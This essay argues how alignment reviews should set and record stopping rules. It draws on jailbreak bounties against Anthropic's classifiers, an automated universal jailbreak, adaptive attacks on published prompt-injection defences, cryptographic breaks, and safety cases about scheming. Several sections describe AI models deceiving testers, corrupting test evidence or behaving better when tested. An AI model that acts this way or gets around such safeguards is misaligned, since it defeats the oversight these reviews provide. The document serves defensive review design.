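In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

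Chance alone could explain the different outcomes. Suppose the two versions were equally strong, and people need 3,700 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. A search of 3,000 hours would then find nothing about 44% of the time, and a search of 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The bounty's clean result could easily have come from a system with the same weakness that the public later found. The public also had an advantage that a criminal would lack, an automatic grader that told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough. The version they tested may also have been weaker than the prototype, which refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

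*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four versions of the filters, each with eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
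|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. Anthropic described the result as "no universal jailbreak yet discovered", so one could still be found.

The production version had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but few were found in any version. The bounty is decent evidence of progress since the last generation, but almost no evidence of progress since the two-stage filter. If the production version were as weak as the two-stage filter, 198,000 attempts would still turn up at most one such vulnerability about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the last generation, that would happen about 12% of the time. Both figures treat the attempts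 as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter also needs a correction. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a cleaner case than the public trial of 2025 because the bounty participants and the outside experts attacked the same system.

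In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced a fully automated way to develop universal jailbreaks. It believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Human attackers had previously spent over 3,700 hours on the classifiers and fully succeeded once. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, says the technique started an era in which jailbreaks are easier to find.

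Anthropic had reported the strength of its filters in hours of human work, which was a reasonable unit while people did the attacking. "1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak" is still true of the people who spent those hours, but it is little help in predicting how long the filter would hold against someone with a good attack program.

### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic came into conflict over a review of the company's model Claude Fable 5, though neither side needed to dispute the review's result. Before the model's release, government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

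According to CNAS, officials heard within days of the release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the safeguards and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic complied by shutting it off for everyone.

Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and replied that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without one. Testers had reported only that they knew of no universal jailbreak, so a narrow bypass doesn't contradict their finding. Officials who wanted to know whether anyone could extract anything dangerous could not learn that from the finding. Anthropic had also said at the launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company's documentation for the model, as CNAS summarises it, reported that UK AISI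 had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

The model returned on 1 July with a new filter. The filter blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only one known technique, and high scores against known techniques have been poor predictors of how well a defence works against new ones.

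### Twelve published defences

The best evidence for this is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which reports new attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Some of the defences were designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document or web page so that an AI assistant that reads it will, for example, send private files to a stranger. The designers of most of the defences had reported that attacks almost never worked, but the new attacks worked more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

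The designers had usually tested their defences with a fixed list of attacks that had worked on older models, or with general-purpose attack programs and little computing time. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

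The defence MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks on a standard list and 96% of the adapted ones. Two other defences, which had let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks, let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. A filter called PIGuard let through 71% of attacks. The success rate of attacks on another defence, MELON, rose from 76% to 95% when the attackers had full knowledge of how it worked.

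The designers' tests were budget-limited reviews with almost no power to detect flaws. Repeating the standard list of attacks a hundred times would not have helped, because it left out the attacks that mattered.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants succeeded every time. The human figure pools the successes of a large crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical contestant would beat the program. But the gap suggests that in late 2025 a developer who relied on automated attacks alone would have missed some successful attacks.

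Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could beat each defence but did not measure how much work it took. Product certifiers would need that measurement too, because they rate attacks by the resources they require. A defence that takes a cluster of processors a day to break may be good enough for a chatbot that recommends films, but Nasr and colleagues think it should not count as secure in the cryptographic sense. They also chose which defences to attack, so their results don't give a failure rate for published defences in general.

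### SIKE and Rainbow

Cryptographers put their schemes through years of serious testing. SIKE is a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to be safe even from a quantum computer. Its underlying scheme dates from 2011. NIST was running a public competition for such methods, in which experts attack one another's entries. SIKE advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*), and Castryck and Decru broke it before the end of that month.

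According to Sutherland (2022), *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, the attack broke the version of SIKE with the lowest security level in less than an hour and the higher levels in about 2, 8 and 20 hours. It solved a smaller challenge version, for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize, in less than five minutes. The attackers' summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *SIKE Broken* (2022), gives the time for the lowest level on a single processor core.

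Before SIKE was broken, the cryptographer Craig Costello defended it in a talk called *The Case for SIKE*. He listed ten points, beginning with "A decade unscathed", and admitted to a strong partisan bias. One slide quotes Daniel Apon of NIST, who called SIKE fantastic but thought the mathematical problem behind it relatively new, and added, "Who knows here?" Costello and Apon both knew about the ten years of failed attacks, but they disagreed about how much confidence that record justified when the problem was still new.

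StatNano (2022) quotes the cryptographer Chris Peikert, who considered the break of SIKE unusual. Schemes that fail usually do so soon after people start to study them, or gradually as attacks improve, but attacks on SIKE went from essentially no progress for 11 or 12 years to a total break. Castryck and Decru list earlier attacks on lopsided variants of the scheme and on an unsafe way of using it, but none of these threatened SIKE itself.

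The attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, well before anyone proposed the scheme. For a decade, critics had enough time, enough computing power and access to the theorem, but nobody had connected it with their problem. A log of the hours they spent would not have shown that this connection was missing.

Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, failed more gradually. Ding and Schmidt proposed it in 2005. Beullens writes in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that progress in attacking it seemed to level off after 2008, until NIST's competition gave people a reason to try again. During the second round, researchers improved one of the main attacks and showed that another was more efficient than people had thought. Rainbow's designers enlarged its parameters slightly. In the third round, Beullens reduced the computation needed to break the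 lowest security level by a factor of 2^20, or about a million, and the designers argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements.

In 2022, Beullens found an attack that recovers a secret key from the second-round version at the lowest security level in 53 hours on an ordinary laptop. Attacking the third-round version would take an estimated 256 times as much work, about a year and a half on the same laptop. At the higher security levels, the new attacks reduced the estimated work, but breaking the scheme was still far from feasible.

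The computation needed for the best known attack on Rainbow fell repeatedly once the competition began, which was a reason to trust the scheme less, even though each year it survived after 2005 seemed to justify a little more trust. It is therefore worth recording when each partial attack appeared as well as the total review effort, although such a record would have given hardly any warning for SIKE.

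### Conjectures that stood for decades

Mathematicians have some confidence in a conjecture that nobody has managed to refute, much as reviewers following an exhaustion-based rule have some confidence in a proposal when they can find no more flaws in it. In 2026, AI refuted several conjectures that had been open for decades.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

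The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that if a map built from polynomials changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must undo it. Somebody used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao discusses it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026). He notes that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample, but that it is extremely quick to verify. Mathematicians could have recognised it at any time since 1939 if someone had shown it to them.

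The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron are connected by a path of edges whose length grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Gil Kalai, who led an open online collaboration on the question in 2010, describes its refutation in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026). OpenAI released the AI-generated disproof on 24 November, and it passed the proof checker Lean.

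None of these searches was an adversarial review with a stopping rule, and many of the mathematicians were trying to prove the conjectures, which weakens the comparison somewhat. But many able people would have been glad to find a counterexample, and they had far longer than any reviewer of an alignment proposal will have. Their failure was good evidence that human mathematicians could not easily find a counterexample. It was much weaker evidence that none existed, since a searcher with different habits of thought could find one in a day.

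A clean result therefore shows only that the reviewers, with the tools they had, found no flaw. Researchers later broke SIKE with a tool from another branch of mathematics that its earlier critics had lacked, and a program outdid the people who had attacked Anthropic's filters by hand.

### The flood of software flaws

The same thing has happened to ordinary software on a much larger scale. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Some of the flaws must be in new code, but others had presumably sat for years in products that had passed all their makers' tests.

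The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. Most of the newly found flaws have therefore done no known harm, and a maker who shipped after a limited review may have made a sensible decision even though the review missed dozens of them. Still, if the share stays the same, doubling the number of recorded flaws doubles the number exploited.

### Reviews that held up

NIST also used an open competition to choose AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic, and made it a standard in 2001. Cryptographers have tried to break it ever since. In *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011) found a way to recover a 128-bit key in about 2^126.1 operations, compared with the 2^128 needed to try every key. That is roughly a quarter of the work, but still impossible to carry out.

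Beullens wrote in 2022 that Rainbow's parent scheme, Oil and Vinegar, had also withstood every attack since 1999 when used with suitable parameters. Rainbow adds a second layer to it. The 2022 attack strips that layer away and leaves an Oil and Vinegar system too small to be safe, so the parent's long record did not carry over to the modified design.

Survivals like these get little attention. Researchers can publish a break of a famous scheme, but they often have nothing to submit after a year of failing to break one. Nearly all of the cases in this section became well known because something broke, so the proportion of failures among them can't be used to estimate how often reviewed systems fail. Some failures are also missing from the public record, because criminals and intelligence services don't announce what they have broken.

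To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to list every system that passed a given type of review in a given year, before knowing which would fail, and then have equally capable people attack each one again. Without that second attack, a system that nobody examined again would be counted as having no failure.

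## How to set and record a stopping rule for an alignment review

Someone who commissions an alignment review can settle beforehand what a pass will mean, even though they cannot rule out a surprise like the attack on SIKE. Defining a pass takes seven decisions: the claim under test, the possible causes of failure, what counts as a break, the budget, how to measure detection power, what reopens the review, and what to publish in advance. The order matters because nobody can set the budget before deciding what the reviewers are looking for. Anyone judging a reported pass can use the same list to see which decisions nobody made.

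### The claim and the possible causes of failure

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of this argument by a team led by Stephen Barrett. The team found no definition of "severe harm" and had to define it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The safety case was also unclear about whether "the model" included memory and tools, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

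Reviewers will struggle to disprove a claim this loose, because the developer can always reply that the harm was not severe or that the tool was not part of the model. A testable claim names the model version, its tools, its users, the harm and its size, and the claim's expiry date. A modest claim is also easier to support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of damage above a stated sum is below a stated percentage. The commissioner should pick the weakest claim that would still justify the decision, since a stronger one takes more work to test.

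The next step is to decide who or what could make the claim false. DeepMind assumed in its argument that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Barrett's team answered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. The team also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release, although that loss is below the team's own $1 billion threshold.

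The system under review belongs on the list too. In a 2025 essay on using AI to do alignment research, Joe Carlsmith warns that scheming systems could corrupt the evidence from tests of their behaviour. If the commissioner takes this possibility seriously, the reviewers need access to the system's internal workings, and they should not let the system run the tests or grade the answers. If the commissioner leaves scheming off the list, the record should state that a pass holds only for a system that isn't trying to deceive its testers.

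### What counts as a break

The terms must specify whether reviewers have to demonstrate a failure or whether a plausible story is enough. Carlsmith's essay gives a reason to prefer demonstrations. He argues that people have a good record of judging research when experiments can correct them, and a much weaker one in fields like philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue. Many failure stories are the kind people judge badly. If an easy experiment could check a story, the terms can require that experiment before the story counts.

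Some stories concern AI systems that nobody has built, so someone has to judge whether those stories are plausible. In ARC's contest, such rulings quickly became close calls. The commissioner should therefore name the judges before the first dispute and include at least one whom the developer did not choose. The judges need a deadline, and the developer needs a fixed number of hours to refute each story, because otherwise it can keep asking for details until the money runs out.

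### Skill, access, hours and compute

The budget should list skill, access, hours and compute separately, because more of one does not always make up for a lack of another. Barrett's team had six members who each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, for a single round of comments. The members knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case.

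The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and saw no unpublished documents, so they spent part of their time working out hazards and system models that the developer might have been able to provide. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A commissioner with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by negotiating access than by paying for another month of review.

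The commissioner also has to decide how to measure detection power. The most direct method is to use seeded flaws, which someone other than the reviewers has to plant and record in a sealed list. The number of seeded flaws has to be fixed before the search begins, because after a clean result everyone involved would like a flattering figure for detection power. If nobody measures detection power, the record should call any figure for it a guess.

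### When another hour is worth its price

In 1988 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows worked out when a company should stop testing a program and release it. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains that their rule compares *f*, the cost of another day of testing (including the cost of releasing later), with *c*, the amount the company saves by fixing a bug before release instead of afterwards.

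In the simplest version, every bug has the same small chance *μ* of turning up on a given day. If testers have found *k* bugs after *t* days, about *k*/(*e*^(*μt*) − 1) remain, and the testers can expect to find *μ* times that number tomorrow. They should stop once those finds would save no more than the day costs:

*cμk* / (*e*^(*μt*) − 1) ≤ *f*

In a worked example with simulated data, *μ* is about 0.019 and each early find saves a fifth of a day's testing cost. After 82 days the testers have found 989 bugs. About 261 remain, and the testers would find about five of them a day. Five finds save as much as a day of testing costs, so the company releases the program with the remaining bugs in it. If each find saved a whole day's cost, the testers would continue until about 52 bugs remained.

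If the testers already knew the average number of bugs in such programs, and the number varied only by chance, the best rule in this model would be to stop on a fixed date, because the bugs they had found would not help them estimate how many were left. A fixed budget can therefore be the right choice even when money is not the main concern.

The model assumes that testers find bugs independently of one another, and it ignores the new bugs that repairs often create. The original rule also requires a known rate of finding bugs, but Dalal and Mallows (1990) later treated variants that do not. *A cost-benefit stopping criterion for statistical testing* predicts failures in the field from the number of copies in use and how much people will use them, so it justifies a longer search for the same flaw in a more widely used product.

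An alignment review may look for a single flaw and find nothing, so there are no past finds from which to project future ones. Reviewers can still compare the cost of searching with the expected value of a find. Suppose a flaw would have a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and finding it would prevent the loss. Finding it is then worth about $10 million. If a reviewer costs $500 an hour, another hour of searching is worth the cost as long as the chance of finding the flaw in that hour is above 500/10,000,000, or 0.00005. This threshold equals one find in 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work by one person.

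Each clean hour makes a flaw less likely, so the reviewers can reach that point without working for ten years. If the chance of a flaw was 0.5 at the start, and reviewers need 400 hours on average to find one that exists, the search should stop after the following numbers of clean hours.

| Value of a find | Stop when the hourly chance of a find falls below | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.0005 | 555 |
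| $10 million | 0.00005 | 1,560 |
| $1 billion | 0.0000005 | 3,410 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0000000005 | 6,170 |
| Unlimited | 0 | No number is enough |

A find worth a million times as much justifies only about eleven times as many hours, because the chance of finding a flaw falls so quickly as the review goes on. But if reviewers put no upper limit on the possible loss, any chance of a find above zero justifies another hour. The economic rule is then the same as the exhaustion-based rule, and they may stop only when they see no chance of finding anything more.

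Even then, more searching can be pointless. The calculation was for reviewers who could find any flaw given enough time. If they again could not find 40% of the possible flaws, they would stop after about 1,220 hours under the rule for a $10 million find, and more hours would hardly lower the 0.30 chance that a flaw remains. The system may still be too dangerous to use at that point, and the commissioner should hire people who think differently or spend the money on limiting the damage.

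Searching is also pointless if no find could change the decision, for example because the company has already dropped the proposal or will release the product whatever the reviewers find. If each hour of delay also costs the public $9,500 in lost benefits, the total hourly cost is $10,000, and the threshold for a $10 million find rises from 0.00005 to 0.001. Anyone who counts unlimited losses from stopping too early also has to consider whether delay could cause unlimited losses.

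The rule is easy to abuse because somebody has to decide how much each discovered flaw is worth. Dalal and Mallows counted the developer's own losses, such as repairs and unhappy customers. An AI developer who did the same would leave out harm to people who never bought the product, and would stop the review too early.

### Keeping a list of doubts

Safety engineers can decide when they are done by tracking objections instead of hours. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, bases confidence in a claim on the reasons for doubt that have been eliminated. The method is now called eliminative argumentation.

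Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs show no errors by users. There are six doubts about this evidence, such as that the experts may have reviewed an old design. The engineers can eliminate four of them. The two that remain are that the users in the trial may have been untypical and that the conditions of use may have been too. Goodenough and colleagues write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six", and warn that it is not a fraction. Adding ten doubts that were easy to answer would change it to 14|16 without making the keypad any clearer, so the two remaining doubts are what matter.

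They admit that people can always raise another doubt. In practice, they stop when further doubts are no longer credible. This is an exhaustion-based rule, but it leaves a list that outsiders can check.

Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for building safety cases, has a similar rule. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) lets developers and assessors stop when they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision, even if other objections are unresolved.

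*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle each doubt a reviewer raises. The reviewer attaches the doubt to one step of the argument, and every claim that rests on that step counts as unsupported until somebody investigates. If the investigation refutes the doubt, the step stands again. If it confirms the doubt, the developers must change the system or the argument, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is small enough. Refuted doubts can stay on file so later reviewers with the same worry can read the answer.

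Residual doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt "minor" if it is tolerable alone but many like it might not be, and suggest that ten such doubts may be acceptable when a hundred are not. If each had a 0.1% chance of being correct and making the claim false, ten could add up to 1 percentage point to the chance that the claim is false, and a hundred could add up to 10. A doubt too serious to tolerate alone can't stay on the list of residual doubts.

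In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023), Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues consider it impractical to require that every doubt be resolved, and they let developers plan for evidence that will arrive later. In their example, inspecting and testing a sorting routine justifies moderate confidence that it has no defects, and a formal proof would raise that to high confidence.

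A weakness of this rule is that the result can depend on who labels each doubt minor or serious. For example, it may be impossible to refute the doubt that an AI system behaves well only because it recognises the tests. A developer can then pass the review by labelling that doubt minor, while a critic can block the system indefinitely by labelling it serious. The judges who rule on breaks should therefore also rule on these labels.

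### The auditor's reasonable assurance

Financial auditors also have to stop before they have checked everything. PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), a standard from the board that oversees auditors of US public companies, requires "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter. This assurance is high but not absolute. Auditors reach it by gathering evidence until the risk of approving misstated accounts is "appropriately low". The standard sets no percentage for this and relies on professional judgement.

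When auditors lack sufficient evidence, they must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the job. Alignment reviewers could do the same. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly want every assessment to end in a signed "sentencing statement", which may conclude that the case is insufficient for a judgement. If an alignment review can only end in "pass" or "fail", reviewers are under pressure to record a lack of evidence as a pass.

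Alignment reviewers would promise too much if they used the auditing term "reasonable assurance" today. Auditors check accounts against written accounting rules and can learn from many past audits, including some that missed a fraud. Alignment reviewers have no such agreed rules and hardly any record of how their passes turned out.

### How AI safety cases have decided

The recent AI safety work that applies these methods has no numerical test for whether reviewers have examined enough objections. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that standards for cars and aircraft set the amount of assurance a given risk requires, but no such standard existed for the most advanced AI. They tried to calculate confidence for a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, so 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each (0.993^7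 is about 0.95). They doubted that anyone could reach such figures for judgements about the future.

Their practical procedure is a search in three stages. The team attacks its own argument, then colleagues elsewhere in the company attack it, and then outsiders do. After each stage, the team repairs what it can and records the remaining doubts as residual. The search therefore ends when the outsiders finish, even if they would have found more with another month.

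The review of DeepMind's case ended after one round. Two members of Barrett's team checked every element of the argument for doubts, and the team developed three longer counterarguments. DeepMind had listed some doubts itself and expected its case to hold in the near future, but it had not estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable. The team holds that nobody can accept a case's residual risks while it has unmitigated doubts. A single serious doubt that stands is enough for a negative verdict, so the team could reach one after one round. It left open how many rounds a positive verdict would take.

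Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask whether the person who signs off on a safety case understands its argument. This is a growing worry now that AI can write a coherent safety case. Their example is an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Its decision-maker has to list what he or she does not understand and explain whether that matters. The researchers devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), from a British doctoral centre for safe AI, finds significant limitations in the way alignment researchers have borrowed from safety engineering, so these methods are still largely unsettled.

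### Reopening the review and publishing the terms

Auditors have rules for problems found after they sign a report. PCAOB's *AS 2905* applies when an auditor learns of facts that may have existed at the date of the report and might have changed it. PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, applies to deficiencies in the audit itself, unless it is probable that nobody still relies on the report.

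An alignment review needs both kinds of trigger, one for a failure that was there all along and one for a mistake in the review. It also needs triggers for later changes. The developer may retrain the system, give it new tools or put it to a wider use. A stronger searcher may appear, as happened when an automated attack got past Anthropic's filters. Ordinary progress can also make a passing result obsolete. Barrett's team pointed out that DeepMind's case depended on the model lacking abilities that developers work to improve because they make products more useful.

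Each trigger for reopening the review should come with a deadline, a person who must act, and a rule for what happens to the system in the meantime. Otherwise the developer can reopen the review, take a year to finish it, and keep selling the product throughout.

The commissioner should publish the terms before the search begins: the claim, the causes considered, the definition of a break, the judges, the budget, the method for measuring detection power and the triggers. This prevents the developer from narrowing the claim after a break and the reviewers from widening it after a clean result. A promise to publish the result whatever it is keeps a company from commissioning five reviews and announcing only the one that found nothing.

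A developer who knows the published terms can tune the system to pass them, so the test questions and the locations of the planted flaws should stay secret until the review ends. The company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the sealed list of questions and locations, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. Fixed terms may also discourage reviewers from following a promising lead outside the scope. Reviewers should report any such find separately, and the decision-maker should consider it even though it doesn't count as a break.

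### A complete record

Suppose a company has a training method meant to make its coding assistant report when its work fails a test. It wants to try the assistant for 90 days with 200 of its own programmers. A person must approve every code change, and the company can switch the assistant off within an hour. The record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For any ordinary programming request, version 2, with four listed tools, hides a failed test from its user in at most 1% of runs. The claim expires on 31 January 2027. |
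| Causes considered | Faulty training, careless users and the assistant itself. Outsiders who tamper with its files are out of scope. |
| Break | An ordinary request for which the assistant hides a failed test in at least 5 of 100 fresh runs, or an untestable failure story that two of three judges find plausible after the company has had 20 hours to refute it. |
| Judges | The company picks one, the reviewers pick one, and those two pick the third. They rule within five working days. |
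| Budget | Four reviewers with at least three years' experience, the model's weights and training data, 10,000 hours of processor time and 560 hours of work, at $500 an hour including computing: $280,000. A repair starts a new 560 hours. |
| Detection power | A second team planted 20 flaws in a copy of the data, code and written argument. The reviewers found 15. |
| Result | The reviewers broke version 1 after 210 hours. The company repaired it, and they found no break in version 2 in 560 hours. |
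| Doubts | The reviewers recorded 31. They agreed that 29 were refuted, and the judges accepted 2 as minor for this trial. |
| Triggers | Any retraining or new tool, a break reported by anyone, an end to human approval of changes, or a searcher who finds two of the five planted flaws that the reviewers missed. The company suspends the trial within one day. |
| Published in advance | On 1 June 2026, the terms and a fingerprint of the list of planted flaws. |

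The company estimated that a hidden flaw would have a 10% chance of costing $10 million before anyone noticed, so finding one was worth $1 million. With a 50% initial chance of a flaw and an average of 400 hours to find one, the economic rule gives a search budget of about 555 hours, which the company rounded up to 560.

Finding 15 of 20 planted flaws suggests a detection power of 0.75, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.91. The clean result therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.20, with a range from 0.08 to 0.33. A sceptical reader might start from 0.7 because version 1 failed, and the record contains everything needed to recalculate the chance as 0.37.

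The company paid for 770 hours of review, but only the 560 after the repair count towards the pass. Two doubts remain: the tests included few rare programming languages, and the assistant may recognise a test and behave better during it. The judges accepted the second doubt as minor because people read every change during the trial. It would no longer be minor if they stopped. An accurate summary would be that four experienced reviewers with full access spent 560 hours on version 2, caught 15 of 20 planted flaws and found no break.

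A one-in-five chance of a flaw may be acceptable for a trial like this, but it would be far too high to justify giving the assistant control of a power grid.

### Matching the rule to the decision

For early research, a plausible failure story should be enough to set an idea aside, and the search for one should be short. Three people can then sort through many ideas in two weeks. But the group relies on the sort of judgement that Carlsmith considers weak, and a persuasive reviewer could get a good method rejected with a bad argument. Research groups can limit the damage by recording each rejected idea with the failure story that led to its rejection, so that anyone who later finds a flaw in the story can reconsider the idea.

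The economic rule suits a deployment that the developer can reverse, as long as the triggers work and someone watches for them. Its inputs are uncertain, and the developer usually supplies them. The deployment may also be less reversible than it looks. One challenge in the RobotCorp study concerns code that is already in shipped products when the company takes the agent offline. Barrett's team describes a slower danger, in which a model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model exploits the gap. Switching off the earlier model would not repair those systems.

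Some decisions can't be undone, such as publishing a model's weights for download, because nobody can collect all the copies afterward. An exhaustion-based rule makes sense for these decisions, with a stated minimum effort and a second team that has a different background. The reviewers should also require evidence beyond tests of behaviour, which Barrett's team considers insufficient by themselves for a decision this serious. The developer should not proceed while the reviewers still have a credible objection that could change the decision.

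That rule may block a safe and useful system for years. It also gives a hurried developer a strong reason to call an irreversible step reversible, so someone else should classify the step. Even a pass would not rule out flaws that neither team could conceive of, which is a reason to look for a way to make the step reversible before extending the search.

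## Whether an effort-bounded rule answers the charge of unfalsifiability

Publishing the terms before a review keeps a developer from redefining a pass afterward, and it could bind the critics too. If the people who expect every alignment proposal to fail agreed beforehand how long they would search and what they would concede if they found nothing, it would be harder to accuse them of inventing objections forever. Whether that would answer the charge of unfalsifiability depends on which of several complaints the accuser is making.

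Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, made the charge in November 2025 against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not against reviews of alignment proposals. They want the theory behind the book to have some evidence in its favour and to make predictions about earlier, weaker systems, though they think it would be unreasonable to demand an existing hostile superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI "functionally unfalsifiable".

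Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence for their theory that AI models have "alien drives". An online appendix to their book lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person, and so fit a theory of human drives better. S.K., who annotated their essay on the forum LessWrong, answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed an unexplained obsession with spirals, and that almost no ordinary person would have reacted as Grok did to a badly written instruction. Because the two sides had not agreed on a definition of "alien" before these events, each can fit the list to its own theory.

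The blogger 1a3orn makes a related complaint in the essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*. SE Gyges recommends it in *against doom and pause ai*, an annotated list of writings against the view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Gyges takes from the essay that people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is catchy than because any particular argument convinces them, and that having many arguments is no merit in itself. If so, refuting one argument will change few minds.

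### A claim, a method and a way of behaving

Critics sometimes direct the charge of unfalsifiability at the claim that no alignment proposal works. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to making this claim when they write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

The charge of unfalsifiability is sometimes aimed at a method of arguing that would reject any proposal, good or bad. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly behaviour reveals little about its motives, because many different goals could lead it to play a friendly role. Barnett and colleagues respond with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone. If the existence of many possible motives were a good reason for suspicion, it would be a reason to suspect everything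 anyone does.

The charge can also be that critics change their standard whenever somebody meets it. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares have consistently argued that their theories were compatible with new evidence that seemed to challenge them. The essay leaves open whether the two reinterpret their old claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything. The remedy depends on which it is. Critics can replace a vague claim with a precise one, but if they reinterpret what they said, somebody has to hold them to their original words.

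Gyges criticizes the pessimists' conduct more bluntly, arguing that they should have changed their minds when it turned out that nobody can build strong AI in a random basement with anything like current technology, and that it is relatively easy to convey human values to a language model. Since they did not, Gyges infers that their position does not rest on evidence and that "the goalposts will always move". This inference is too quick, because someone who fears what an AI would do once nobody could stop it may not care where its developers built it, and may think that an AI could understand human values without acting on them. But that person should still say what evidence would be reassuring. Gyges does the equivalent for the opposite view, and would worry more if any of the technical arguments on the list proved very wrong. Gyges considers the shakiest of these to be the argument that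 AI will keep needing enormous amounts of energy.

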